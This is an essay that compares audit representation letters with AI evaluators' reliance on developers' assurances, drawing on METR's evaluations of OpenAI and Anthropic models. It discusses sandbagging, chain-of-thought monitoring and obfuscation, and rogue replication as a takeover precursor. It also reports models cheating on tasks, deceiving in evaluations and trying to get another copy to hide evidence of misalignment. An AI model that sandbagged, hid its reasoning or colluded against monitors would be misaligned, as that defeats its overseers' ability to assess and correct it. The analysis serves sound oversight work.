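# Management representation letters as a model for AI evaluators' reliance on developer claims

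## What a management representation letter is, and why AI evaluators might need one

A management representation letter is a letter in which a company's executives confirm certain matters to the company's financial auditor. They sign it at the end of the audit, and the auditor does not report without it. Under international and US auditing standards, the auditor must ask for the letter but may not treat it alone as enough evidence for anything in it.

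Organisations that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities are in a similar position to auditors. They depend on what the developer tells them about the model, and they cannot check much of it. Unlike auditors, they have no agreed form for requesting this information and no agreed rule for how far to rely on the answers. The management representation letter is an obvious template for both, though audits and model evaluations differ in ways that affect how much of it applies.

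### How a financial audit works

A company's management (the executives who run it) prepares accounts showing what the company owns and owes, and what it earned and spent over the year. Outsiders use the accounts to decide whether to buy the company's shares, lend it money or sell to it on credit. They have no practical way to check the figures, and management often has reasons to want them to look good. An independent auditor therefore examines the accounts and gives an opinion on whether management has prepared them fairly under the applicable accounting rules.

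The auditor gathers evidence to reach that opinion. Audit staff write to the company's bank to confirm balances, trace a sample of sales back to orders and deliveries, question employees, and watch the company count its stock. The standards require "sufficient appropriate evidence", which means evidence that is plentiful, relevant and reliable enough to support the conclusion. An auditor who cannot get this evidence has to qualify the opinion or, in the worst case, issue a disclaimer of opinion, a formal statement that no opinion on the accounts is possible. The auditor also reports to those charged with governance, the people who oversee management, usually the board of directors or its audit committee.

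Auditors state the limits of their opinion in writing. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt. Its standard on fraud, *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), is accompanied by specimen auditor's reports. In these, the auditor claims "reasonable assurance", a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. This assurance covers only material misstatements, meaning those that could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. The auditor also warns that fraud is harder to detect than honest error, since it may involve collusion, forgery or deliberate omission.

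### The letter

The standard on representation letters is ISA 580. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) issues a national version, and holds that an auditor who complies with it can also comply with the international text. The definition in XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580 Written Representations* (2011) is short: a written representation is a statement that management gives the auditor in writing, either to confirm particular matters or to back up other evidence. The accounts themselves do not count, nor do the books behind them. The representation letter is the document, addressed to the auditor, that contains these statements. (In New Zealand the directors usually give them, because the law there generally makes directors responsible for the accounts.)

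In practice the auditor writes the first draft. KPMG's *Management Representation Letter* (2025), a guide for US federal bodies under audit, has the audit team send out a draft a month or two before the end of the financial year and warns clients to expect few changes. The signers are normally the chief executive and the chief financial officer. XRB's specimen letter includes statements along these lines, in paraphrase:

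- We have met our responsibility for preparing the accounts, and they give a fair picture under the applicable rules.
- You have had access to every relevant record we know of, and to anyone here you needed to question.
- Every transaction is in the books.
- We have told you about any fraud we know of or suspect that involves management or staff with important roles in the company's controls, and about allegations that have reached us from employees, former employees, analysts or regulators.
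- The errors that remain uncorrected are too small to matter, even when added together, and we attach a list of them.

A sentence such as "every transaction is in the books" is a completeness statement, in which the signer asserts that nothing is missing. Other statements concern the future. In the US specimen letter, for example, management states that it has no plans that may materially affect the recorded value of the company's assets. An optional knowledge qualifier, "to the best of our knowledge and belief", comes before the list and limits each statement to what the signers know and believe. XRB's specimen pairs this qualifier with a confirmation that the signers have made the enquiries they thought necessary to inform themselves.

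Most of this is routine, and auditors ask for nearly the same statements every year. The rule about how much auditors can rely on those statements is the part relevant to AI evaluation.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Under paragraph 3 of ISA 580, written representations are necessary information for the audit and count as evidence, as do management's answers to the auditor's questions. Under paragraph 4, however, they are never enough by themselves to support a conclusion about anything they cover. There is no exception for trivial points, or for signers whom the auditor has every reason to trust.

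Under paragraph 4, even reliable statements from management also do not change the nature or extent of the other evidence the auditor obtains. If a finance director of proven honesty signs a statement that the stock in the warehouse exists, the auditor still attends the stock count, with the same care as before.

The letter is necessary evidence, so even a very thorough audit is incomplete without it. XRB's guidance gives the example of an auditor who wants to conclude that management has provided all the relevant information it agreed to provide. The auditor cannot conclude this without asking management and getting confirmation, because other evidence alone cannot show whether someone has withheld something. If the signers will not confirm that they have met their responsibility for the accounts, provided the agreed information and recorded all transactions, the auditor must disclaim an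 opinion. The auditor has more discretion over most other matters. Other ISAs require some statements, and the auditor requests any others that seem necessary to support the rest of the evidence.

ISA 580 was written partly to limit "possible over-reliance on representations by auditors", according to a guide to the standard by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants in England and Wales. That helps explain why the standard-setters spelled out that a signature does not prove a statement is true. A signed statement is easy to obtain, and an auditor short of time may be tempted to use it in place of slow or awkward work.

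### From custom to requirement

US accountants were discussing management representation letters by 1941 at the latest, when the profession's committee on auditing procedure published the American Institute of Accountants' *Clients’ Written Representations Regarding Inventories, Liabilities, and Other Matters* (1941) in the Journal of Accountancy. US auditing standards did not require the letters for another 36 years. The institute, by then the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), issued a draft rule on 31 January 1977, AICPA's *Proposed statement on auditing standards* (1977), and the final version later that year. AICPA's *Client representations* (1977), which is Statement on Auditing Standards No. 19 (SAS 19), required independent auditors to obtain certain written representations from management.

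SAS 19 lasted two decades before SAS 85 replaced it in 1997. The new standard drew about 30 comment letters, and *Management representations SAS* (Journal of Accountancy, 1997) quoted Gerson, the chairman of the drafting group, as saying that virtually none raised a major issue. *Talking With the Auditor* (Gibson and Gerson, 1998) explained the differences between the two standards to practitioners. Both standards included the warning that management's representations are no substitute for audit procedures. SAS 85 added a duty to investigate when other evidence contradicts a representation, and to consider whether reliance on management's other statements is still justified. It also added a list of specific representations, which largely matched what auditors were already collecting. The drafters had found that firms dated their letters in widely varying ways, so they included guidance on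 dating. On this account, SAS 85 mostly wrote down existing practice, and its substantive addition was the requirement to deal with contradictory evidence.

For companies listed in the US, the rules now come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002. The board took over SAS 85 and kept amending it. PCAOB's *AU Section 333 Management Representations*, the version in force until the end of 2016, includes an amendment for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2014 that added a requirement for management to confirm it had not kept any side agreements, written or oral, from the auditor. The standard is now AS 2805. Its counterpart for private companies and government bodies is the AICPA's AU-C 580, on which KPMG's guide is based.

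When the IAASB recently revised its fraud standard, it also amended the two appendices of ISA 580, the international standard on representation letters, but left paragraphs 3 and 4 unchanged. One of those appendices is the specimen letter. In the old specimen, management discloses fraud by people outside management and the control staff only if it could have a *material* effect on the accounts. The new one drops "material", so any effect is enough. Management must also state that it has appropriately fulfilled its responsibility for controls against fraud, as well as acknowledge that responsibility.

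The IAASB's *ISA 570 (Revised 2024) Going Concern* (2025) requires auditors to request further representations about going concern, meaning whether a company can stay in business. The IAASB released the standard on 9 April 2025 in response to corporate failures that had raised questions about auditors' responsibilities. Previously, auditors had to request representations on this subject only if they found events that might cast significant doubt on the company's survival. Paragraph 39 requires them to ask in every audit. Management has to address whether its method, assumptions and data are appropriate, and whether it has disclosed every such event it is aware of. If there are any, paragraph 40 requires the auditor to ask also about management's plans for dealing with them, including whether the plans are feasible and whether management intends to carry them out and is able to.

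Both revisions take effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025). If a company's financial year is the calendar year, they will first apply to the audit of its 2027 accounts, so its executives will probably sign the longer letter in early 2028.

### An outside evaluation of a frontier model

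Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The company that trains one, the developer, tests it before release and sometimes lets an outside evaluator, such as a government institute or a non-profit, run its own tests and report on the model's capabilities or risks. The evaluator's work may take days or weeks, often under pressure from a launch date.

An evaluator usually receives a connection to the model, through which it sends prompts or has the model work with software tools, and it records the output. The developer normally keeps the training data, the training records and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its behaviour. The connection is to a particular checkpoint, or saved version of the model, and the developer may continue training after saving it. Some evaluators can also read the chain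 of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, which ordinary users may see only in summary or not at all.

With this much access, an evaluator can learn a good deal about a model without relying on anyone's word. It can set the model tasks in programming, computer intrusion or biology and compare the scores with those of human experts. It can also try to get past the model's refusals, and repeat a test to see how much the results vary.

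When a model fails a set of tasks, the evaluator cannot easily conclude that it is incapable of that kind of task. One reason is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Better instructions, more computing time per question or a little extra training on similar tasks can raise a score considerably, so a low score may reflect weak elicitation by the evaluator. The developer's staff have usually spent longer with the model and know whether they have got better results from it, but the evaluator learns this only if they disclose it.

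Another reason is sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model might sandbag if training has left it with a tendency to score low whenever its input looks like an evaluation. Evaluators would naturally look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought. But if the developer's training penalised suspicious-looking reasoning, the model may have learned to produce innocent-looking text without changing its behaviour, and a clean chain of thought would then be weak evidence that it isn't sandbagging. An outsider can hardly tell from the text alone whether the developer's training included such a penalty.

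The evaluator also cannot easily tell whether the checkpoint it tested is the version customers will get, or whether its test questions were in the training data, which would inflate the scores. It cannot see how the developer's own employees use the model inside the company, perhaps months before release and with fewer safeguards. On each of these matters, the evaluator either leaves the question open or relies on developer assurances, which are statements by the developer that partly support the evaluator's conclusion. METR, a US non-profit evaluator, has already obtained such assurances from OpenAI.

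An auditor checks the claims management makes in its accounts, whereas an AI evaluator makes its own measurements and relies on the developer's statements as premises that connect those measurements to a conclusion about risk. If a premise is false, the conclusion can be wrong even though the evaluator ran every test properly. Auditors also agree written terms of engagement with management at the outset. These specify what information management will provide, so they define what it is confirming when it later says it has provided everything relevant. Evaluators often lack such terms, and without them a developer's statement that it has shared "everything relevant" has no fixed meaning.

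AI evaluators would plausibly get some of the same benefits from a letter that auditors do. XRB's guidance suggests that asking for written rather than spoken answers may prompt management to think about them more rigorously, and that a refusal or a change of wording may alert the auditor to a problem. This is the standard-setters' reasoning, not a measured effect, but it seems at least as likely to hold for an engineer who would otherwise answer on a call. The assumption that the signer is in a position to know may not carry over. Executives can generally find out whether their company recorded its sales. A developer can state what it did in training and what its staff observed, but it may not know whether its model sandbags, and a signature on that point would give the evaluator only the developer's opinion. What would evaluators gain from a formal letter over the informal answers they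 get now, and what would it not give them, however carefully it was worded?

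## How AI evaluators now rely on developers' statements

Some evaluators already ask developers for written statements, and summaries of a few of the answers are public. METR obtained such statements from OpenAI for at least three models between August 2025 and June 2026. It documented those for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, most openly, listing OpenAI's assertions next to the assumptions that depended on them.

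### The evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In this evaluation, published in November 2025, METR examined whether the model, or anything OpenAI might build in the following six months, could bring about either of two developments that METR regards as precursors to an AI takeover. One is AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other is "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run without humans and keeps people from shutting it down.

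METR tested the model on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model was roughly on trend. METR then used pessimistic assumptions to project a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and chose 20 hours as an upper bound. It thought models below that level were unlikely to do either of the things it was worried about, and concluded that the risk was low unless the trend broke.

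The argument fails if the measured time horizon is far below what the model can do. METR checked some of the ways this could happen. It ran the model in OpenAI's Codex software, which seemed to do worse than METR's. It also examined 81 transcripts in which it could read the chain of thought, and found no sign that the model was holding back (sandbagging). An automated monitor covered 51 of these and flagged seven, which METR's staff judged to be false alarms. Staff read the other 30. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier dataset, and METR described its evidence on this point as weak.

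METR relied on OpenAI's statements for much of the rest. It wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and had assumed for the assessment that they were true.

### Five assumptions and what OpenAI asserted

METR published the assertions in its own summary, which it considers accurate, and says that OpenAI gave it some further detail.

METR assumed that OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide relevant information or otherwise make the evaluation misleading. OpenAI asserted that it had not artificially suppressed any relevant capabilities and that there had been no direct training pressure on the model to hide or obscure misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought. METR's reading of the 81 transcripts relies on the second assertion. That assertion does not rule out indirect pressure, since training that rewarded only the final answers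 might still have changed how the model reasons.

On sandbagging and tampering with evidence, METR assumed there was no reason to expect a large jump in ability over existing models. OpenAI asserted that the capabilities METR measured fitted the trend, given the increase in effective training compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It added that there was no particular reason to think GPT-5's chain of thought was harder to monitor than METR would assume. The published statement names GPT-5, although METR was evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An auditor would return a management representation letter that named the previous year's accounts. The wording here may be a slip, since a nearly identical sentence appears in the August checklist for GPT-5, or OpenAI may have said nothing on this point about the newer model.

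METR also assumed that its results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew. OpenAI asserted that there was no known evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results, and that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. The second assertion is a narrow completeness statement. It doesn't cover a technique that improved performance substantially but not "drastically", or one known only to a team that nobody consulted.

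Another assumption was that the model had no unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage evidence-gathering, safety work or security inside OpenAI. OpenAI asserted that it was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation functions, and that it did not let the model access or perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. Managers should be able to establish these facts because they concern the company's own conduct, but that conduct is easy to change. The assertion is in the present tense, so OpenAI could have started using the model for safety work a week later without making it false.

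The remaining assumption was that METR's inputs to the 20-hour upper bound were reasonable. METR's summary contains no assertion for this assumption, only a note that OpenAI had shared related confidential information. METR partly explains this in a footnote. Its projection allowed for OpenAI having used similarly capable models internally 60 days before release, a figure METR chose before hearing anything from OpenAI. The confidential information then let METR make "a more confident determination". Readers have to trust both OpenAI and METR's account of what OpenAI told it.

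Some of these assertions are easier to disprove than others. Whether OpenAI let the model perform security-critical functions unsupervised has a definite answer in the company's records. "No particular reason to expect" reports someone's opinion, which would be hard to prove false whatever happened later. The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this problem is general. In her view, AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, so talk of "verifying" and "auditing" them is premature. METR's list is more structured than most of what developers publish, but about half of it seems open to her objection.

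OpenAI's statements also supported parts of the argument outside the list. METR put more weight on its finding that the model was only a modest, on-trend improvement than on its search for sandbagging. It based that finding on its own impressions and tests, but also on OpenAI's expectations from scaling laws and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If OpenAI had been mistaken about the model in some general way, several apparently separate pieces of evidence could have been wrong together.

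### The order in which things happened

The evaluation took about two weeks, and METR published the dates:

- 4 November: METR gets access to an early checkpoint.
- 5 November: METR gets a version of it with visible chain of thought, and sends OpenAI the checklist of questions.
- 7 November: METR gets access to another checkpoint.
- 10 November: OpenAI answers the most critical portions of the checklist.
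- 11 November: METR learns that it should treat the checkpoint of 7 November as final.
- 12 November: METR learns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint, and that it should ideally run its evaluations again.
- 14 November: METR sends OpenAI a preliminary version of its report.

OpenAI gave its most important answers a day before METR knew which checkpoint was final. METR collected its main results after the notice of 12 November. If OpenAI's answers of 10 November included the statement that no known evidence contradicted METR's core results, OpenAI made that statement before those results existed. METR's timeline shows no later confirmation, though OpenAI reviewed the preliminary report and could have objected then. The timeline also gives no date for OpenAI's answers to the less critical questions.

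None of this suggests bad faith. OpenAI appears to have passed on the news of the bug promptly, even though this disrupted everyone's schedule. But it gave its answers partway through the work, and the process apparently had no step at the end for OpenAI to confirm that they still held for the final model and results. Financial audits include such a step, because auditors get the representation letter at the end.

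### The checklist before and after

METR first used the checklist for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the testing and safety document it published with the model on 7 August, contains three pairs of assumptions and "example" assertions, covering training, sandbagging, and consistency with OpenAI's own evidence. The pairs on internal use and on the projection were new in November.

In August, OpenAI asserted that there were no elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. In November, it asserted instead that it had shared any such techniques with METR. OpenAI may have had some by then, but the change could equally be just tidier wording, since the later assertion is also compatible with there being none. Auditors treat a change like this as a reason to question the company. METR may have done so, but the published material does not show whether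 it did.

The summaries are also all that the public has. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted "additional details and specific language" about the GPT-5 checklist from its public report. He added that no redaction had affected METR's conclusions or tone. This may well be right, but the exact wording determines how much such a statement commits the developer to. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether OpenAI's answers carried a knowledge qualifier or who gave them.

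METR said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements and its monitoring of the chain of thought were not misleading. According to the system card, the background information from OpenAI gave METR much higher confidence in its conclusions than it had reached in earlier pre-deployment evaluations. This is METR's judgment of its own method, and nobody has measured how often such answers are correct. It is still informative that a short list of answers changed experienced evaluators' confidence this much, so a wrong answer could have changed it by a similar amount in the other direction.

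By June 2026 METR was requesting more information from developers, but its own measurements had become less reliable. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received updated answers to the key claims in a questionnaire it had developed for its pilot Frontier Risk Report, along with the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and access to the raw chain of thought. The model cheated so often on the tasks that METR did not consider its main measurement, the time horizon, robust. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

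METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's information had helped METR interpret a measurement in November 2025, but in June 2026 it partly replaced one. METR did not reproduce the updated answers in its summary, so the public has less information about them than it had in the two earlier cases.

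OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this openness reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring worked and that OpenAI would report what it found. But METR worried that future models with few reported incidents might have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine whether a model has done so, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

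### Who controls the published text

METR conducted both of the later OpenAI evaluations under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve what METR published. METR describes an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review.

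OpenAI's legal rights went further than this understanding. METR acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked it from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluations as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public can rely on METR to provide. METR still calls the evaluations an excellent step forward and supports trying out the mechanics of outside evaluation without the friction of formal oversight.

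An audit client gives its auditor a representation letter but does not get to approve the auditor's report. OpenAI, by contrast, both made statements to METR and held a veto over the conclusions METR drew from them. There is no sign that OpenAI misused this veto, and METR would presumably have objected if it had. But a reader who sees only a favourable report cannot rule out that an unfavourable one was blocked.

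Payment is less of a concern here. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. But it depends on developers for that access, and evaluators in that position may be reluctant to press for an awkward answer.

### Practice at other evaluators

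Other evaluators have generally published less about what they took on trust. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on advanced models. The reports came from developers and from outside bodies including METR, Apollo Research (an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by models) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The paper scored each report from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly it covered matters such as the assumptions behind the evaluation.

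Twelve of the 20 reports stated some of their assumptions, but none did so comprehensively. Seven gave some information about the evaluators' access and resources, and three gave some about how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Apollo's January 2024 report and the AISI reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each scored 1 for assumptions, while an earlier UK AISI report scored 0. METR's reports on o1 and on a Claude model also scored 0, so METR changed its practice considerably when it listed developer assurances in 2025.

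These scores measure what evaluators reported and are weak evidence of what they asked for. AISI, for example, may obtain detailed assurances in private. Apollo's contribution to the GPT-5 system card covers 26 evaluations and over 4,600 samples. Its main finding is that GPT-5's reasoning version acted deceptively in roughly 4% of runs, compared with 8% for an earlier OpenAI model. Apollo observed this behaviour itself, so the finding depends less on the developer than METR's projection does. It still depends on premises that Apollo would struggle to check alone, since the model was sometimes aware that it was being evaluated.

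No standard requires evaluators to ask for assurances or to publish them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says its guidance on third-party assessment describes current and emerging practice because prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". It recommends that developers give assessors the documentation they need, but "only the minimum information necessary". Companies understandably want to protect training data and model weights, but this recommendation is close to the opposite of audit practice. In an audit, management confirms that the auditor has had access to every relevant record management knows of, and a developer that followed the recommendation could not honestly sign an equivalent statement.

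### Levels of reliance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed proposal for describing how much an assessment relies on the developer's word. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The lowest is a short engagement that depends heavily on the company's statements, and the highest is a system of continuous verification that should work even against a company trying to cheat. Several of its authors work at METR or Apollo, so the lowest level probably reflects how such evaluations are done in practice.

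| Level | Typical engagement | Weight on the company's word | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months, mostly testing the model through a connection | Heavy: the auditor takes statements largely at face value | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months, with logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Moderate: statements guide the work, but conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
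| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years, with authority to examine any system or decision | Low: the auditor directly verifies every material part of the safety argument | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous, with checks on the computing hardware itself | Close to none | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The inputs at AAL-1 include "written representations" and "attestations about training processes". METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fits this level closely: it involved two weeks of access, a visible chain of thought and a list of unverified statements about training. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. They want the most advanced developers to move to AAL-2 soon, and consider the two highest levels not yet feasible.

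At AAL-1, an evaluator may reach a conclusion that depends on a statement unsupported by other evidence, which ISA 580 does not allow a financial auditor to do. Brundage and colleagues concede that engagements at this level would not count as audits under some other fields' standards. AAL-2 is the lowest level that resembles an audit in this respect. Each level adds to the inputs of the one below, so an AAL-2 auditor would still collect written representations but would no longer base the main conclusions on them, much as under ISA 580.

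AAL-2 would also address some of the weaknesses in the METR case. The auditor would reproduce a sample of the developer's own evaluations, look for sandbagging with access to the model's internals, and confirm that the tested model is the deployed one. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more. An AAL-2 auditor would still assume that the company was not actively deceiving it. Auditors at the two lower levels can find errors but are less likely to find fraud.

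### From statements to access at Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows evaluators moving beyond a checklist, though unevenly. On 28 October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR asked Anthropic for assurances similar to those in the GPT-5 checklist, then followed up in writing and interviewed employees. METR thought this back-and-forth was valuable.

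Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May, drew on further non-public material from Anthropic and on evidence from METR's previous review, which was of a different Anthropic report. That evidence included five passages redacted from the public version of that earlier report, a draft of an internal review of it, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. So an evaluator can depend on a developer for most of its information and still reject the developer's argument, provided that the developer supplies enough detail to reveal the argument's weak points and doesn't just assert that the risk is low.

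Shallower engagements also continued. In September 2026 METR (2026) summarised a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that included tests over 10 business days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR noted that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

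According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space, and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees may publish without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman to offer employee-level access.

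On 5 November, METR published two assessments from a separate high-access project that began before the embedding arrangement. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report would have been less able to reach that second conclusion.

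Deeper access makes METR less dependent on the developer's word, but it doesn't do the same for anyone else. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and say when they depended on redacted material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. Readers of financial accounts never see the auditor's working papers either, but they do have published standards for how the auditor used them.

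### When the developer did not know

The clearest failures on record concern the chain of thought, which is also the subject of one of the assurances METR relied on most. Anthropic and OpenAI have both found that they accidentally exposed their models' chains of thought to the scoring process during training, which risks teaching a model to write innocent-looking reasoning.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, collects the Anthropic cases from the company's own documents. In a risk update for its Mythos model, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought (CoT) to the reward function, the part of training that scores the model's output. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody had noticed it for a long time. The system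 card for Opus 4.6 had already disclosed a separate error, which exposed the chain of thought in far fewer episodes near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its processes after finding the earlier error, and that it evidently had not done enough to prevent another.

At OpenAI, models that scored other models during training could see the chains of thought of the models they scored. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI discovered this after it built a system to detect such training and ran it on past training runs. OpenAI had a policy against grading chains of thought directly. It named GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of its smaller or faster models among those affected. It did not name GPT-5's reasoning version or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the discovery does not show that the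 assurances OpenAI gave METR about those two models were false. But OpenAI could have given the same assurance about GPT-5.4 Thinking in good faith, citing its policy, and been wrong.

In these cases, the developers did not know that such training had taken place. A statement that it had not would have been sincere but false. Adding "to the best of our knowledge" would have made the statement true but no more useful to the evaluator. OpenAI corrected the record by searching its training runs. An evaluator would therefore learn more by asking what the developer had done to check than by asking for a firmer denial.

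Misunderstanding inside a company can have the same result. Redwood lists another case in which Anthropic exposed the chain of thought of an older model, Claude Opus 4, and attributes this to miscommunication rather than a technical fault. Some people at the company presumably knew what the training involved while others believed something different, so the answer an evaluator got would depend on whom it asked.

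OpenAI also appears to have been honestly ignorant of a possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it told METR that a checkpoint was final. The next day, it told METR that the checkpoint's results might be unreliable. This correction came before METR published anything, and METR could rerun its tests. In the chain-of-thought cases, the correction came after people were already using some of the models.

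METR's disagreements with Anthropic over the February and August risk reports differ from these failures because METR questioned Anthropic's reasoning or its judgment about a threshold, and did not accuse it of misstating a fact. A signed letter would have made little difference, because the signers could have sincerely held the view that METR disputed.

None of the cases involves evidence of deceit, and Redwood calls the training errors accidental, though it severely criticises Anthropic's processes. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the developers discovered or disclosed most of these problems themselves, which a company hiding something would be unlikely to do. Evaluations at AAL-1, the level of most of the work so far, also cannot detect intentional concealment.

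## Deciding which claims a written statement can support

In the chain-of-thought cases, a developer could have signed a false statement in good faith. Auditors face the same problem, and sometimes dishonest clients too, but their standards still count management's statements as evidence. *ISA (UK) 500* (2020) is the UK edition of the international standard on audit evidence, issued by the Financial Reporting Council, the country's audit regulator. It defines audit evidence as the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the audit opinion, which is broad enough to include a signed letter. The definition also covers a refusal to sign, which the guidance gives as an example of missing information that is itself evidence.

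The definition leaves open how good the evidence is. Under the standard, that depends on its relevance, meaning how directly it bears on the point at issue, and its reliability, which depends mostly on where it came from and how the auditor got it. A representation is usually very relevant, because the auditor drafts it to address the exact point in question. It is less reliable, because the people who sign it prepared the accounts that the auditor is judging, and they usually want a favourable opinion.

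### How auditors rank evidence by reliability

ISA 500 and its US counterpart, PCAOB's *AS 1105*, rank evidence by a few rough comparisons. Under both, evidence is generally more reliable when:

- it comes from a source independent of the company (a "knowledgeable" one, in the PCAOB's version)
- the company produced it under effective internal controls
- the auditor obtained it directly, for example by watching staff carry out a control instead of asking them whether they do
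- it is an original document and not a copy or a scan.

ISA 500 also prefers documents to spoken evidence, a comparison that is missing from the PCAOB's list.

A representation letter does poorly on this ranking. Its source is inside the company, and the auditor learns the facts only through the signer. It is an original document, but that mainly makes it reliable evidence of what management said. The ranking also favors documents, but the FRC's example compares a written record made at the time of a meeting with a later spoken account. A letter that an executive signs months after a training run is written but is also a later account, so this preference helps it less. The developer's training logs would be better evidence, although they come from the same company.

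These comparisons have exceptions. One in the FRC's guidance matters a lot for AI, which is that an independent source may not know the facts. Redwood Research, for example, applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its training from shaping the chain of thought. It based this partly on how openly OpenAI's models described their intentions to misbehave, and partly on what it had heard about efforts inside the company. OpenAI then searched its past training runs and found the accidental grading. Redwood was independent and well informed for an outsider, but it had not seen the training runs. An auditor can often find a source that is both independent and knowledgeable, such as the client's bank, but for most questions about training, the people who know the facts work for the developer.

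Under AS 1105, collecting more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate" for poor quality. If ten executives sign the same statement about training but all asked the same engineer, the evaluator has only one engineer's opinion. The PCAOB also holds that questioning company staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion about a relevant claim in the accounts. The FRC's version says that questioning alone is "ordinarily" not enough, but notes that it may produce evidence of a misstatement. An admission that something went wrong is stronger evidence than an assurance that nothing did, because the speaker has less reason to invent it.

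Outside evidence becomes less reliable if the company handles it before the auditor receives it. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to evaluate electronic information that a company received from others and passed on. They must find out where it came from and how the company handled it, and test either whether the company altered it or the controls that would prevent this. An evaluator would have similar reasons to ask a contractor directly for its test report on a model, even if the developer had already forwarded a copy.

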